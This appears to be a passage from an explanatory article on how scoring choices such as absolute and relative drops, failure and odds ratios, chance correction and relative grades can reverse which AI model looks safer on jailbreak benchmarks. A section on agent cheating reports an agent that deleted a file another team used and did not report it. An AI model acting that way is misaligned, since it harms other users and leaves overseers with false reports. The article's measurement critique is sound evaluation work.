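# How normalization and averaging change which AI model looks safer

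## Safety scores, scales and what a comparison assumes

A safety benchmark is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare how AI models respond to harmful requests. The result is usually a percentage. Before concluding that one model is safer than another, evaluators tend to subtract that percentage from another, divide it by a baseline, or average it with the results of other tests. These calculations can change which model looks safer even though the models' answers stay the same.

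Two invented models, A and B, are each given the same 1,000 harmful requests twice, once in plain wording (the normal condition) and once with a jailbreak (the harder condition). A jailbreak is text meant to keep a model from refusing. We assume the results have no random variation.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, normal condition | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) | A |
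| Safe answers, harder condition | 700 (70%) | 450 (45%) | A |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points | B |
| Relative drop | 22% | 25% | A |
| Failure ratio, harder to normal | 3.0 | 1.4 | B |

The absolute drop is the normal score minus the harder score, which is 20 points for A and 15 for B. The relative drop divides that difference by the normal score, so A loses 22% of its 90 points and B loses 25% of its 60. The failure ratio divides the number of unsafe answers in the harder test by the number in the normal test. A's unsafe answers rise from 100 to 300, a ratio of 3, and B's rise from 400 to 550, a ratio of about 1.4. A behaves better under attack, scoring 70 to B's 45. But the more robust model, the one that a jailbreak damages less, is B by absolute drop, A by relative drop and B by failure ratio. From here on, a reversal means a different verdict on the same two models that comes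 only from how an evaluator scores the same results.

### From answers to a percentage

A safety percentage is a rate calculated from a judge's marks on a model's answers to a set of test prompts, called items. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for particular phrases, or another language model. In the simplest design, the judge takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for jailbreak tests. The share of cases that a model handles safely is its safe rate, and the remaining share is its failure rate. Papers on jailbreaks usually report the failure rate, calling it the "attack success rate".

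Two further steps turn rates into a judgment about which model is safer. Normalization rescales a score against a reference, such as the model's own starting level, the score expected from guessing, or the spread of scores across a group of models. Aggregation combines many results into one number or ranking.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited a release of the public leaderboard HELM Safety in which two language models grade each answer on a five-point rubric. The leaderboard averages the two grades, then averages over all the prompts in a dataset, and reports a single normalized mean across five datasets. Stewart and colleagues needed plain passes and fails, so they counted an answer as a pass only when both judges gave it full marks. On that count, the models in the release passed 67% of the prompts in HarmBench, one of the five datasets. A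 more lenient cut-off could only have raised that figure for the same answers.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in measuring human sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether sensation can be measured at all, and its members had not agreed after seven years of debate. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which rescalings leave a scale as useful as before. For example, a length scale is just as useful after converting inches to centimetres, but not after squaring every length.

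His four types were nominal (numbers used only as labels, as on football shirts), ordinal, interval and ratio. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) added others, including the absolute scale.

| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Example | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing transformation | Hardness of minerals | Which is greater |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Also which difference or which mean is greater |
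| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight | Also "twice as much" |
| Absolute | None | Number of people in a room | Everything, including the number itself |

An increasing transformation is any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores, however unevenly it stretches the gaps between them.

The table relies on Suppes and Zinnes's rule that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every permitted rescaling of its measurements. In their example, today's high is 110°F and yesterday's was 100°F, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, the highs are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. Whether today is "ten per cent hotter" therefore depends on the temperature scale. Ratios of differences are the same in both scales. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either Fahrenheit or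 Celsius.

The rule applies to whole statements, so Suppes and Zinnes don't say that addition is allowed on one scale and forbidden on another. It is meaningful to say that January's mean temperature was higher than February's, even though computing the means involves adding temperatures, because changing the unit and the zero point affects both means in the same way. It is not meaningful to say that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's, because changing the zero point shifts the sum twice as much as the single temperature and can make the statement true or false.

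### An exact count of cases, an uncertain measure of safety

A safe rate is based on a count, such as 900 safe answers out of 1,000, and a count has no unit to choose. Suppes and Zinnes class counting as an absolute scale. Stevens, who had no such category, put it first among the ratio scales. Percentages, however, do not fit neatly into his scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, point out that a percentage has a limit at both ends, so one cannot even shift it by a constant.

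Problems arise when someone treats the tally as a measure of how safe the model is. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which an evaluator defines a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and the resulting rate would be exact, but it would have nothing to do with safety. In their serious example, one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first succeeded more often in the test, but the judgement that it is the better jailbreak goes beyond the test and needs separate support.

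Suppose the safe rate reflects a real quantity, a model's tendency to behave safely, and rises as that tendency grows. (Whether safety is one quantity is a separate problem.) The model with the higher rate is then the safer one. The gap between two rates may still mislead, because the rate may not rise linearly with the tendency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and ability tests on a common scale, assumes an S-shaped curve, with scores rising roughly linearly with capability in the middle of a test's range and flattening towards 0% and 100%. On a standard curve of that shape, an improvement of one unit raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

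The opening table has a close parallel in memory research. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) retells a 1978 argument by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus that a steeper drop in recall does not by itself show faster forgetting. Two groups of people see five letters and try to recall them after a short delay and again after a longer one. Group A's recall rate falls more steeply than group B's. If the recall rate rises with the strength of a memory along a curve, group B's memories may be fading just as fast or faster. The inference that group A forgets faster is valid if the recall rate is a linear function of memory strength, but an experimenter who sees only recall rates cannot check that. The same doubt applies to rates of safe answers, and so to any claim that model B is more robust because it lost 15 points where model A lost 20.

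Moving every score onto an S-shaped curve does not remove the doubt, because the curve, like a straight line, assumes which steps are equal. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites the objection that the hidden scale in such a model is merely convenient, since any increasing transformation of it yields an equally valid model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the questions of what real-world quantity a benchmark's scores are meant to measure and whether differences between scores can be interpreted. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even an ordering, such as "at least as capable as", has to be transitive and consistent across repeated tests before it can support a scale.

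One good solution is to drop the hidden quantity and care about the rate itself. Suppes and Zinnes allow this for mental tests. They argue that a count of correct answers is beyond dispute as a count, and that its usefulness depends on what it predicts, such as success in college. For AI models, the equivalent would be a test whose prompts are a fair sample of what users will send and whose failures all do about the same harm. The failure rate would then measure the expected harm per request, and a gap of five percentage points would mean fifty more bad answers in every thousand. Existing benchmarks offer little assurance that they meet these conditions. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, and that share need not match how often users make such requests.

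Even a perfect sample of real requests would not resolve the disagreement in the opening table. The jailbreak reduces A's safe answers by 200, or 22%, and B's by 150, or 25%. A has the larger absolute drop and B the larger relative drop, and both comparisons are meaningful for counts. Measurement theory can rule out some comparisons as artefacts of the scale, but it gives no basis for choosing between two sound ones that answer different questions.

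### Lord's football numbers

Stevens concluded from his classification that researchers should use only statistics that suit the type of scale. Means and standard deviations require at least an interval scale, so strictly speaking nobody should compute them for ordinal data, and by his account most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. But he accepted that averaging ordinal data had a "pragmatic sanction" because it often gave fruitful results, and wrote that the error depended on how unequal the steps of the scale were. Averaging HELM Safety's rubric grades treats the steps on its five-point rubric as equal, so the average is wrong to the extent that they differ.

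Frederic Lord worked on test scores at the Educational Testing Service. Lord (1952), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, called the rule a "libel" on his trade. A year later Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, published a story that statisticians still quote. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that theirs are too low. A statistician computes the mean of all the numbers in the machine (54.3), their standard deviation (16.0) and the mean of the freshmen's numbers (50.3), finds that a random draw would give a gap that large less than once in a hundred times, and concludes that somebody has tampered with the machine. The professor protests that shirt numbers are labels and can't be added. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't know that", meaning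 that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

Lord was right that the laws of sampling hold for any numbers, and the freshmen did have a grievance. It is less clear whether the story counts against Stevens. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, observe that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine's bias towards low numbers, which the mean measures on an interval scale, and not about the players, whom the numbers merely label. The two also report that Lord conceded in 1954 that, for a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold whatever the choice of scale, one should use methods that rely only on order.

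Velleman and Wilkinson also dissent, for a different reason. They argue that the same number can belong to several scale types depending on the question. If a raffle's organisers hand out numbered tickets in order of arrival, the winning number 126 is a label to someone checking her ticket, a headcount to someone looking round the room, and a position in the queue to someone who arrived too early to win. Following the statistician John Tukey, they add that real measurements are often nearly interval, and that treating them only as ranks discards useful information. This argument has some force for AI scores. An S-shaped curve is roughly straight in the middle, so it would be pedantic to say only that 45% is lower than 55%.

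The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965) proposed judging a statistic by the statements someone makes with it. Mayo-Wilson reaches a similar conclusion sixty years later, arguing that computing and testing a difference in means needs no theory of measurement, but drawing a conclusion about the attribute behind the numbers does. This seems the right way to treat safety scores. An evaluator may average any scores, but when the result is used to call one model "safer", readers can fairly ask whether the claim would hold on another, equally defensible scale.

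### Where reversals come from

Applying the same increasing transformation to every score on a single test preserves the order of the models: if A scored higher than B before, it still does afterwards. Such transformations include subtracting a fixed chance level, dividing by the best possible score and taking logarithms. Rounding can turn a narrow lead into a tie, but it cannot reverse the order.

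The guarantee does not cover comparisons of differences. If we take natural logarithms of the four rates in the opening table, A still leads in both conditions. But A's fall from normal to harder is now 0.25 and B's is 0.29, so B has the larger fall even though it lost fewer points on the original scale. The relative drop favours A for the same reason, since a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Only the rescalings allowed for an interval scale, which multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, are guaranteed to preserve every comparison of differences.

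Rescaling scores can also change which model has the higher average. Suppose model C scores 50% and 90% on two tests and model D scores 69% and 72%. D has the higher mean, 70.5% against 70%. If all four scores are written as proportions and squared, D still scores higher on the first test and C on the second, but C now has the higher mean, 0.53 against 0.50. Stevens used squaring as a diagnostic, because a scale that serves its purpose just as well after squaring is not an interval scale. If C had scored higher on both tests, it would have kept the higher mean under any increasing transformation. Mayo-Wilson illustrates this with a cross-country race. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the order of finish alone proves that the first team's average time was faster.

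The remaining source of reversals is a change in what the test counts, rather than in how its scores are scaled. Allowing ten attempts per request instead of one, or using a stricter judge, may change how the models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask whether two attack success rates estimate comparable quantities before comparing them.

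## Absolute and relative drops

The absolute drop, the relative drop and the failure ratio can give different answers about which model a jailbreak damages less. A fourth measure, the odds ratio, uses the same two safe rates. Suppose a jailbreak lowers model A's safe rate from 90% to 80% and model B's from 60% to 52%.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
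| Absolute drop | Normal safe rate minus harder safe rate | 10 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop divided by normal safe rate | 11.1% | 13.3% | A |
| Failure ratio | Harder failure rate divided by normal failure rate | 2.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Odds ratio | Harder odds of failure divided by normal odds of failure | 2.25 | 1.38 | B |

The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the safe rate. A's odds rise from 10/90, or 0.11, to 20/80, or 0.25, which is 2.25 times as high. B's rise from 0.67 to 0.92, or 1.38 times. Dividing the failure ratio by the share of safe answers that the model keeps gives the same result: A keeps eight ninths of its safe answers, and 2 divided by 8/9 is 2.25. When failures are rare, a model keeps nearly all its safe answers, so the odds ratio and the failure ratio almost coincide. (The logarithm of the odds ratio is a difference between two logits,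 a scale that matters most near the ceiling.)

B looks more robust on three of the four measures, but that count doesn't establish that it is more robust. A is still much safer under attack, at 80% compared with 52% for B.

### When points and proportions disagree

Suppose A starts at a safe rate of *a* and loses *x* points, while B starts lower, at *b*, and loses *y*. B loses less in points when *y* is smaller than *x*. A loses less in proportion when *x*/*a* is smaller than *y*/*b*, which is the same as saying that *x* is smaller than *y* times *a*/*b*. The two measures therefore disagree exactly when

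*y* < *x* < *y* × (*a*/*b*).

In the example, *y* is 8 and *a*/*b* is 1.5, so the measures disagree whenever A loses between 8 and 12 points, and A loses 10.

When the two measures disagree, relative drops always favour the model that started higher and absolute drops favour the one that started lower. The reverse is impossible, because A, which started higher, would have to lose fewer points than B and yet a larger share of a larger starting score. The range of drops that produces a disagreement shrinks as the starting scores approach each other. If A starts at 90% and B at 88%, and B loses 8 points, the measures disagree only if A loses between 8 and 8.2 points. If the starting scores are equal, absolute drops, relative drops, the failure ratio and the odds ratio all rank the models the same way, because each then depends only on the score in the harder condition.

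Adding the other two measures makes the disputed range much wider. In the next table, B still falls from 60% to 52%, but A's fall from 90% varies.

| A's fall | A looks more robust by | B looks more robust by |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | All four measures | None |
| 2 to 3.3 points | Absolute drop, relative drop, odds ratio | Failure ratio |
| 3.3 to 8 points | Absolute drop, relative drop | Failure ratio, odds ratio |
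| 8 to 12 points | Relative drop | Absolute drop, failure ratio, odds ratio |
| Over 12 points | None | All four measures |

If model A lost 2.5 points and model B lost 8, A could still look less robust by failure ratio, because its failures would have risen by a quarter (from 10% to 12.5%) and B's by a fifth (from 40% to 48%).

Disagreements like this occur in published results. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems in nine languages, then changed the numbers in each problem and added an irrelevant sentence. Averaged over the languages, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 52.1% for Qwen 3 32B and from 79.1% to 71.4% for GPT-OSS 120B. Qwen lost fewer points (6.8 against 7.7) but a larger proportion of its score (11.5% against 9.7%). By the formula above, the two measures would disagree for any GPT-OSS loss between 6.8 and 9.1 points.

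### The case for dividing by the starting score

The best reason to prefer relative drops is that a model cannot lose more points than it started with, so a low original score limits the absolute drop. In Twi, a Ghanaian language, Qwen 3 32B solved 5.6% of the original problems and 2.2% of the altered ones, while GPT-OSS 120B went from 44.8% to 31.5%. Qwen lost only 3.4 points and GPT-OSS lost 13.3, but Qwen lost 61% of its original score and GPT-OSS lost 30%, so it would be strange to call Qwen the more robust model.

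In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) argue for relative drops with a milder example. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%, both lose 5 points, but the first loses 6.25% of its original accuracy and the second 8.33%. They say the absolute drop doesn't reflect how significant the loss is for each model, and that dividing by the original accuracy makes losses comparable across models and benchmarks. Researchers who study sensitivity to prompt wording often report the same fraction as a "performance drop rate".

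Samsami and colleagues used the relative drop to test whether larger models are harder to mislead. They added a false hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that the correct answer was A when it was B. They tested eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, and concluded that the larger model in each family consistently had the smaller relative drop.

Their appendix gives the scores behind this conclusion for ten benchmarks and four model families, which makes 40 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The larger model has the smaller relative drop in 32 of the 40 and the smaller absolute drop in 25. The two measures disagree in seven comparisons, and the relative drop favours the larger model in all seven because that model started with the higher score. The largest disagreement is on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the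 smaller Mistral model fell from 43% to 4% and the larger from 67% to 21%. The larger model lost more points (46 against 39) but a smaller share of its score (69% against 91%). Rounding to two decimal places could explain three of the seven disagreements.

The general finding holds on both measures, though it is weaker in points. But "consistently" is too strong for the individual benchmarks. In seven other comparisons, including those for all four model families on LogiQA 2, a test of logical reasoning, the larger model did worse on both measures.

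### Problems with relative drops

The average of several absolute drops equals the drop in the average score, but the average of several relative drops can differ greatly from the relative drop in the average score. In Xu and colleagues' data, Qwen 3 32B's average score has a relative drop of 11.5%, but the average of its relative drops in the nine languages is 23.3%. Most of the difference comes from Twi, Igbo and Yoruba, where the model started at 27% or lower, so losing a few points was a large relative drop. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two figures are 9.7% and 11.2%. The gap between the models is therefore about two percentage points by the first method and about twelve by the second. A reader who sees only an "average relative drop" can't tell which method the evaluator used.

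Low starting scores also raise the question of what the model had to lose. In Samsami and colleagues' results, the smallest Gemma model fell from 29% to 0% on a test with five options per question, a relative drop of 100%. Guessing alone would score about 20%, so most of what it lost may never have been knowledge. (Correcting for chance changes the denominator, and with it the relative drop.)

Relative drops do not remove the influence of the starting score either. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets under 24 variations, such as paraphrases, different temperatures and stray text. They called a model robust on an example if it gave equivalent answers under every variation. Across models and datasets, average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.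 These variations were harmless, so the result does not show that jailbreaks work the same way. If they do, comparing a model that starts at 90% with one that starts at 60% largely compares their starting scores, whatever denominator is used.

Comparing models with similar starting scores avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how one adjusts for the starting score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the larger and smaller GPT-OSS models scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.

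Studies that use the same formula can reach different conclusions. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) also divides the loss by the starting score, and finds that larger models are not reliably more robust to slight rewording or reformatting of a programming task. Its largest drops reach 90%. In that part of the study, however, the normal score is based on one version of each problem, while in the harder condition a model gets credit only if it solves all five altered versions. A model that is right only some of the time would score lower under this stricter rule even if the alterations had no effect on it, so some of the drop comes from the rule.

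### Counting failures instead of successes

The most serious objection to the relative drop is that it depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Suppose one model's safe rate falls from 99% to 98%, and another's from 80% to 70%. If the evaluator counts safe answers, the first model looks far more robust, because it has lost about 1% of them while the second has lost 12.5%. If the evaluator counts failures, the second model looks more robust, because its failure rate has risen by half, from 20% to 30%, while the first's has doubled, from 1% to 2%.

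Both ratios describe the same answers. The relative drop divides the lost points by the safe rate, while the failure ratio divides them by the failure rate and adds one. When the safe rate is near 100%, the first denominator is large and steady and the second is close to zero. The absolute drop is the same size whether one counts safe answers or failures, since each point lost from one is added to the other. The odds ratio doesn't depend on this choice either, because swapping safe and unsafe only inverts it. Here it is 2.02 for the first model and 1.71 for the second, which ranks them in the same order as the failure ratio. The odds ratio is still one scale among several rather than a neutral standard, and few people have an intuition for odds.

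Medical researchers have argued about this for decades. Sheps (1958), in *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?*, pointed out that a treatment's relative effect can look very different depending on whether one counts deaths or survivors. She proposed comparing death rates when a treatment prevents deaths and survival rates when it causes them. Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in a paper with the same title, worked out causal assumptions under which the ratio she preferred stays the same across groups of patients. Doi and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable Utility of the Relative Risk in Clinical Research*, wanted to replace risk ratios with odds ratios. Critics answered that odds ratios also vary with patients' baseline risk.

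Sheps's reasoning applies fairly directly to jailbreaks. If an attack turns one in five of a model's otherwise safe answers unsafe and never does the reverse, a model that answers safely 90% of the time falls to 72%, and one at 60% falls to 48%. The relative drop is 20% for both, which matches the strength of the attack. The absolute drops are 18 and 12 points, and the failure rates rise by factors of 2.8 and 1.3, even though the attack worked equally well on both models.

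A filter that catches half of all unsafe answers cuts a failure rate of 10% to 5%, and one of 40% to 20%. The failure ratio is one half in both cases, but the absolute gains are 5 and 20 percentage points. So the relative drop is the natural measure for attacks that only turn safe answers unsafe, and the failure ratio is the natural measure for safeguards that only turn unsafe answers safe.

A real attack can make some of a system's answers worse and others better. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a jailbreak benchmark, tracks changes in both directions and notes that an attack's odd wording can confuse a system into giving more acceptable answers. For all but one of the paper's attack methods, at least one system became safer under attack. Rabbi and colleagues define a separate measure that counts every changed result, whether the altered prompt broke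 a correct program or fixed an incorrect one. Without such counts, a small drop might mean that the attack changed few results, or that it changed many in both directions.

### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark that Goel and colleagues describe, from the industry association MLCommons, measures the effect of jailbreaks as an absolute drop. Its "Resilience Gap" is the safe rate on ordinary prompts minus the safe rate on the same prompts after testers apply an attack. In MLCommons's example, a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points.

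In the October 2025 draft release, the testers ran 39 text models on 1,200 prompts covering 12 hazards. The average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* correctly calls this a fall of 19.81 percentage points, but MLCommons' question-and-answer page calls it an average reduction of "19.81%". Readers could easily mistake that for the relative drop, which is 24.8%. The failure rate roughly doubled, from 20.1% to 39.9%.

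The choice of measure changes which hazard looks most exposed to jailbreaks. The table shows three of the twelve.

| Hazard | Normal safe rate | Safe rate under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points | 28.9% | 3.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 points | 29.4% | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points | 10.8% | 1.2 |

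Hate has the largest absolute drop and the largest failure ratio of all twelve hazards. Weapons has the largest relative drop, but its lead of half a percentage point is too small to base a policy on, and it ranks only seventh by failure ratio. The result for sexual content matters more, because jailbreaks affect it least on every measure of loss, yet it has the lowest safe rate under attack. Models already gave so many violating answers without jailbreaks that the attacks could add fewer new ones.

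Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before releasing a system. If this limit were the only requirement, a system that was already unsafe without an attack would meet it more easily. The benchmark reports the safe rates with and without an attack as well as the gap, and a release rule should include at least the safe rate under attack.

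Reporting the gap to two decimal places also overstates its precision, because a language model judged the answers. On a 921-item test set that the team altered with the attack methods, the judge wrongly passed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. If these error rates held in the main results, a true safe rate of about 81% under attack would be reported as 60%. They cannot also hold for the ordinary prompts, because a judge that flags 29.7% of acceptable answers could never report a safe rate above 70.3%, and the reported average was 79.9%. This calculation is rough because error rates vary with the mix of answers, but it suggests that the judge was harsher on attacked prompts and that a good part of the 19.8-point gap could be judging error instead of extra harm.

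### AILuminate grades

MLCommons grades a system's safety by dividing the percentage of its answers that violate the benchmark's standard by the percentage for a reference system (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring systems' scores, among systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Only the top grade has an absolute threshold.

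The cut-offs in the last column come from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for the jailbreak release. They imply that the reference system violated the standard in about 15.4% of its answers.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in the jailbreak release |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 7.7% |
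| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 46.3% and above |

Dividing by a shared reference keeps the systems in order within one release, but the grades hide large differences. In the jailbreak release, a system with 8% violating answers and one with 23% would both be Good. A change in grade can also be a poor guide to the size of a drop. A system whose violations rise from 7% to 8% under attack loses a grade, while one whose violations rise from 8% to 23% does not. Goel and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. The attacks lowered the score of every system, so the four that kept their grades may still have become much less safe.

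Grades from different releases are harder to compare. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard. If the reference rate fell from 15.4% to 6%, a system with 10% violating answers would go from Good to Fair even if its answers stayed the same. Each hazard has its own reference score, so a Good for privacy may reflect a quite different failure rate from a Good for hate.

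MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from its first full version. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. MLCommons warns that a good grade indicates comparatively low risk and does not mean that a system is free of risk.

A reasonable argument for a relative standard is that it tells a buyer how a system compares with what is available. Ghosh and colleagues add that it reduces the effect of judging errors, because the judge makes the same errors on the reference system. That works if the judge inflates every system's violations by the same factor, but their judge leans towards false alarms, which mostly add to the count rather than multiply it. Suppose the reference truly violates the standard in 1% of answers and another system does so in 4%, which would be graded Poor. If the judge catches every real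 violation but also flags 5% of acceptable answers, the measured rates are about 6% and 9%. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and the system is graded Good.

Grades based on ratios also start to overlap as the reference rate approaches zero. Once the reference rate falls to 0.2%, half of it is 0.1%, so every system that meets the rule for Very Good also meets the rule for Excellent. If the reference rate fell to 0.03%, a system with 0.09% violating answers would meet the rules for both Poor and Excellent. Only the fixed threshold for Excellent would keep its meaning.

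### Cheating rates at the two ends of a scale

Agent tests now produce failure rates close to zero and well above 50% in the same ranking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

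InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The gap between the two lowest rates is smaller than the gap between the two highest in percentage points (3.3 against 11.9), but larger as a ratio (about 5.1 against 1.2).

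| Comparison | Difference | Ratio of cheating rates | Ratio of clean-run rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (0.8%) and Fable (4.1%) | 3.3 points | 5.1 | 1.03 | 5.3 |
| Grok (50.9%) and Gemini Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 points | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.6 |

In percentage points, the gap between Grok and Gemini Flash is more than three times as large as the gap between Astra and Fable. By the ratio of cheating rates, the gap between Astra and Fable is far larger, since Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra. By the ratio of runs without cheating, the gap between Grok and Gemini Flash is again larger, because Grok had 32% more clean runs than Gemini Flash, while Astra had only 3% more than Fable. The order of the four models is the same on all three measures.

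A company choosing an agent for routine work would probably find the difference in points most useful. Over 1,000 runs like those in the test, it would expect 33 more cases of cheating from Fable than from Astra, and 119 more from Gemini Flash than from Grok. The ratio matters more if the company plans to run an agent millions of times, or wants to know how much closer one developer has come to eliminating cheating.

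Ratios of small rates are also sensitive to small changes in those rates. If Astra's rate had been 1.6% instead of 0.8%, the ratio of Fable's rate to Astra's would have halved to 2.6, while the difference would have shrunk only from 3.3 points to 2.5. Headline writers can make the same gap look large or small by choosing which measure to report. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, cheats nearly 40% more often than Astra, which amounts to three more runs per thousand.

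### Uplift as a ratio or a difference

The same choice arises when researchers test whether AI could help people build weapons. In an uplift trial, they give some participants access to an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do at a task that stands in for a step in making a weapon. They can report the result as the ratio of the two groups' success rates or as the difference between them.

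Suppose one model raises the success rate in a trial from 2% to 6%, and another model, in a separate trial, raises it from 40% to 70%. The first model triples the success rate but adds only 4 percentage points, while the second multiplies it by 1.75 and adds 30 points. A safety threshold of "twice the success rate" would flag only the first model, and a threshold of ten points would flag only the second. If we count failures instead, the first model reduces them only slightly, from 98% to 94%, and the second halves them, from 60% to 30%.

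Whether the difference or the ratio is better depends on how closely the trial matches the real threat. If the participants resemble the people who might actually try, the difference is more useful, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes. Usually the match isn't that close. The real task is longer and harder than the test, and the real success rate without AI is likely to be much lower, so analysts have to apply the result to a different baseline. If the model multiplies the chance of success by the same factor at any baseline, they should use the ratio. But a tripling measured at a baseline of 2% can't hold at every baseline, since tripling a 40% success rate would give 120%. A threshold stated as a ratio therefore needs a stated baseline too.

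## Tests that can be passed by guessing

Relative drops can mislead when models can score points by guessing. Random guessing among four options gets about 25% right, so a model that falls from 40% to 25% has lost its whole advantage over guessing, even though its relative drop is only 37.5%.

Evaluators can allow for this with a chance-corrected score. If *s* is the score and *c* is the chance level (25% with four options),

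chance-corrected score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Random guessing then scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. A score of 80% on a four-option test corresponds to knowing about 73% of the answers.

If a model starts at *s* and ends at *e*, the relative drop in its corrected score is

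(*s* − *e*) / (*s* − *c*),

because the factor 1 − *c* cancels. The correction leaves the lost points alone and divides them by the part of the starting score that lies above chance. In this four-option example, that changes which model looks more robust.

| | Model A | Model B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 80% | 40% | |
| Score in the harder condition | 70% | 36% | |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 4 points | B |
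| Relative drop | 10/80 = 12.5% | 4/40 = 10% | B |
| Relative drop after chance correction | 10/55 = 18.2% | 4/15 = 26.7% | A |

Subtracting 25 points for guessing removes less than a third of A's starting score but more than half of B's, so correcting relative drops can only shift the comparison in favor of the model that started higher. If B loses 4 points and A loses between 8 and 14.7, the correction changes which model looks safer from B to A. The correction can't reverse a comparison of absolute drops on a single test.

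The same reversal occurs in published data. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. On the English version of MMLU, a broad four-option exam, Llama 2 7B fell from 40% to 29% and GPT-4o from 84% to 58%. The raw relative drops are 27.5% and 31%, so the much weaker model looks slightly more robust. Corrected for guessing, the drops are 73% and 44%, and Llama 2 7B falls from third to fifth most robust of the 16 models.

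Sánchez Salido and colleagues corrected their scores for chance but calculated percentage drops from raw accuracy. They explain in a footnote that the corrected score is not on a ratio scale, because its origin is not zero, so it can't be used to calculate percentages. That objection seems to apply at least as well to raw accuracy, since a model that knows nothing can get about 25% on a four-option test by guessing. If models either know an answer or guess at random, a model that knows nothing has a corrected score of zero on average.

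### Correction changes the weights in an average

Chance correction can also change which of two models has the higher average if the tests have different numbers of options, such as two on one test and ten on another.

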